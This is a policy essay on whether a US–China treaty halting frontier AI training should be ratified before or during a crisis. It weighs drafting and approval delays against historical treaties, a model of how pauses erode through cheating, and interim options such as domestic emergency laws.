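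Ratifying early may not be realistic anyway. Legislators would have to accept a possibly enormous cost to a leading industry because of a danger that many of them doubt, and a treaty with no deadline can go unratified for years even when few people oppose it. Scholefield and colleagues, who want a treaty, concede that people may respond only to concrete harm. They recommend compulsory reporting of AI incidents, partly to build support. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim similarly writes that "nothing spurs Congress into action like a crisis".

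A dormant treaty could also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in 2025 would therefore allow, by 2028, a model that would have needed 27 times that much computation in 2025. A single invention can also lower the requirement suddenly, as the transformer did by a factor of about seven.

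The draft agreement lets a technical body revise the thresholds. Its director can change them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both agree. That would keep the limit current but make the treaty harder to ratify in advance, because legislators would be approving a number that officials could later lower. Germany's parliament insisted on voting before its representative accepted new lending tools for the European Stability Mechanism, and the country's constitutional court would probably look closely at a similar power over a whole industry.

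Finally, a crisis brings money and people. *The Scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on how to verify limits on advanced AI, and suggests that an emergency could plausibly multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. On this view, elaborate verification technology can wait, because governments would not trust unfamiliar tools in the first weeks and could develop them much faster afterwards.

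### The case for ratifying beforehand

The parties would still have to agree on terms. *The Scramble* lists many unsettled questions the president would need to ask, including what the companies would promise, how anyone would notice that the limit had started to bind, whether safety research could continue, what China would want, and who could end the pause. If those questions are still open when the meeting begins, two to four weeks is a very short time to answer them. Eurozone governments took more than a year to write the ESM treaty, even though they were allies and disagreed mostly about money.

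Leaders would also argue about whether the danger was real. Tests of AI models are a weak basis for a halt. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The dispute over Fable suggests how this argument might go. Officials thought the jailbreak justified shutting the model down, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw no need to. They disagreed even though they were in the same country and discussing one fault in one product. American and Chinese officials would have less shared information and more reason to suspect a trick.

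Advance ratification could settle who judges the facts and by what standard, though not the facts themselves. Even choosing the judges is difficult. The conditional treaty gives the job to national safety institutes, but when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official one, only five organisations that covered similar work between them.

A crisis frightens legislators, which helps ratification, but the companies with the most to lose from a halt would also oppose it most actively then. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. Before a trigger, those losses are uncertain and some years away. After it, specific companies would know which training runs they had to stop, perhaps with very large sums already spent.

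There may be no deal that both the United States and China would accept. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this objection to Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause in 2035. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks Washington would reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Verification cannot resolve this conflict over terms, and neither can alarm by itself.

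Friedman's objection applies to both routes, but it is worse for a plan that depends on a crisis. Governments that negotiate early and find no terms they can all accept can change the offer, add other benefits or try again after an election. If they find this out during the emergency, they no longer have time for those steps.

### What ratification adds to an executive pause

If a president can order a pause within hours, a treaty would mainly make that pause harder to end and more credible to the other country.

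A pause by executive order lasts only as long as the executive wants it to. Hashim points out that Trump's supporters may be happy with the White House's present discretion over AI, but will not be if the Democrats win in 2028. The Chinese government would have even more reason to worry, given how often the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The draft also allows other members to use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force against a country that is developing superintelligence. It seems unlikely that a president could accept such terms for long without legislators' support. Ratification, together with the domestic laws that usually accompany it, would also give officials money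 for inspections and clear authority over private companies.

Ratification would not stop a country from cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show why even a ratified pause could weaken over time. In the model, a country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, about 11% in the main example, and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. When the leader pauses, the gap narrows and the follower has less left to copy, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

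If both countries pause training but keep installing chips, a country that secretly resumes has more computing power than it had at the start and reaches the old frontier sooner. After two years, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than a country gains from the agreement. That happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works.

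These numbers are illustrative. Gan fitted the model to a 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the model does not confirm that figure. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a treaty would need limits on new chips or cheaper monitoring as well as signatures. It also weakens the case for a long wait, because countries with more equal computing power have less time to respond to each other. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

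### A worked timeline

The time between a crisis and a working halt can be split into three parts:

*T* = *D* + *A* + *S*

*D* is the time spent drafting and negotiating, *A* is the time from signature to entry into force, and *S* is the start-up time officials need to put the halt into practice. The table uses historical figures for *D* and *A*.

For drafting, the estimate uses 21 days if a nearly finished text exists, the time from the opening of the Moscow talks to the signing of the test ban treaty in 1963. If only guidelines exist, it uses 153 days, the time from the Chernobyl explosion to the adoption of the notification convention. If there is no draft, it uses 412 days, the time the ESM treaty took from decision to final signature. For approval, it uses the 66 days the test ban treaty took and the 238 days the ESM treaty took. It assumes that start-up takes 30 days, enough to decide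 that the trigger has occurred and put inspectors into the largest data centres.

The windows of three, six and twelve months, counted as 90, 180 and 365 days, are also assumptions. The hope in *The Scramble* is that an interim deal would provide three months. Scher and colleagues think the United States could pause alone for six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan estimates a catch-up time of twelve months, close to the essay's own guess of 10 to 14 months. The longer estimates allow for the follower having less to copy once the leader stops.

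| Route | Drafting | Approval | Start-up | Total days | Windows it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis ratification, no draft | 412 | 66 or 238 | 30 | 508 or 680 | None |
| Crisis ratification, guidelines only | 153 | 66 or 238 | 30 | 249 or 421 | 12 months, with the faster approval |
| Crisis ratification, nearly finished draft | 21 | 66 or 238 | 30 | 117 or 289 | 12 months, and 6 with the faster approval |
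| Agreed text, ready to sign | 0 | 66 or 238 | 30 | 96 or 268 | 12 months, and 6 with the faster approval |
| Nearly finished draft, applied provisionally from signature | 21 | 0 | 30 | 51 | All three |
| Advance ratification | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | All three |

Crisis ratification does not fit the three-month window in any row of the table, even with an agreed text and the fastest approval. With a nearly finished draft and the 1963 approval time, it would fit fairly comfortably within six months. With the 2012 approval time, it would take most of a year.

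Advance ratification removes the drafting and approval time. In the faster case, which starts from a nearly finished draft, this cuts 87 of 117 days, or about three-quarters of the delay. In the slower case, which starts from only guidelines, it cuts 391 of 421 days.

Ratifying a halt in advance does not remove start-up time, which could be much longer than 30 days. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days after entry into force to find all their covered chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but moving smaller clusters might require new buildings. If states left all of this until the trigger, a treaty ratified years earlier would still miss a three-month window. This is a good reason to make only the halt conditional and to have inspections and chip registers running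 beforehand, as the conditional treaty proposal now does for audits and reporting.

The table understates how long crisis ratification takes, because it counts only from when governments begin to negotiate seriously, and they may spend months reaching that point. The Moscow talks of 1963 opened more than eight months after the missile crisis. A similar delay would use up the six-month window before talks opened. Advance ratification could also face a delay, though a smaller one, if the parties disagreed about whether the trigger had occurred.

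*The Scramble* relies on an executive pause, which changes the comparison because governments could ratify while it was in effect. But a three-month pause would have been too short for any of the crisis ratifications in the table. The fastest would have missed the deadline by six days and the slowest by more than a year. An interim deal would therefore need to be renewable from the start, and both sides would need a reason to renew it. Otherwise it could end as suddenly as the nuclear testing moratorium did in 1961.

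### Options between the two

Governments that cannot ratify a halt in advance could still remove some of the delay.

The easiest step is for governments to agree on a text and leave it unsigned. Diplomats could negotiate it quietly, and no parliament would have to vote. This would save the most time in cases that start without a draft, and it would show whether Friedman is right that the two sides' terms do not overlap. An unofficial draft is useful but does not replace a text that governments have agreed on. The Scher and colleagues draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and some details of monitoring to unwritten annexes. A similar unfinished annex has held up the pandemic agreement for over a year. Even a text that governments had agreed on would need regular revision while it remained unsigned, and a government could reopen any part of it when a crisis came.

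Legislators could also pass a domestic law in advance that allows the government to stop training above a set threshold if a named body finds a defined sign of danger. In the United States this would be ordinary legislation, which does not need two-thirds of the Senate. Without such a law in place, the domestic powers might come well after a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but the law applying it to American companies dates from 1998. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington might also have to compensate owners if it took control of their chips, which would be much easier to arrange before an emergency.

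Such a law would help whichever kind of agreement followed. It would give an executive pause a firmer legal basis than an improvised use of export controls, and it would let a president promise China something that American courts were likely to uphold. One country could pass it without waiting for the other. But it would also give a lot of discretion to whoever is in office. Hashim criticises the present arrangement, saying the White House "can't keep making it up as it goes along", and a vague emergency power would not be much better. The German rulings on the eurozone rescues suggest that a more acceptable version might include a precise trigger, a time limit and a continuing role for parliament.

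Provisional application would let a halt start on signature, but only if states already had the necessary domestic powers. It accounts for the difference between 117 days and 51 days in the table.

Used together, these three steps could be almost as quick as advance ratification. If the text were agreed, the powers were in place and the parties applied the treaty from signature, a halt would take about 30 days plus the time leaders needed to decide to sign. But a government that wanted to keep training after the trigger could decline to sign, and no other country would have a legal complaint. If it had already ratified the treaty, it would have to break it or argue that the trigger had not occurred.

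That difference may justify years of work on ratification for a government that expects its rivals to hesitate. But a treaty can be ratified only if legislators vote for it. Domestic authority looks like the better place to start, because it removes a real delay, requires no foreign consent and would also be needed for most versions of a ratified halt.

### What exists so far

States have already written a binding AI treaty without an emergency. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, sets out broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols.

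A halt could in principle be a protocol to a convention of this type. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, discussed in the same review, recommend listing the planned protocols at the outset and setting a timetable for negotiating each one. That might let drafting start before a crisis, but it would do little to speed approval, because states would normally have to ratify the protocol separately. The Council of Europe would also be an awkward forum for a halt, since China is not a member.

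Scher and colleagues point to a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. In their first stage, they would build on it with a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both commitments would be far easier to keep than a halt, because neither requires a company to stop training.

There has also been little preparation for a sudden deal. *The Scramble* notes that AI companies have been giving sustained attention to slowing down, but it does not treat an emergency meeting as imminent. For now, it recommends that specialists work out which existing tools a government could use in the first few weeks, from thermal imaging of data centres to chip export records. It also recommends that someone write the president's briefing memo now.
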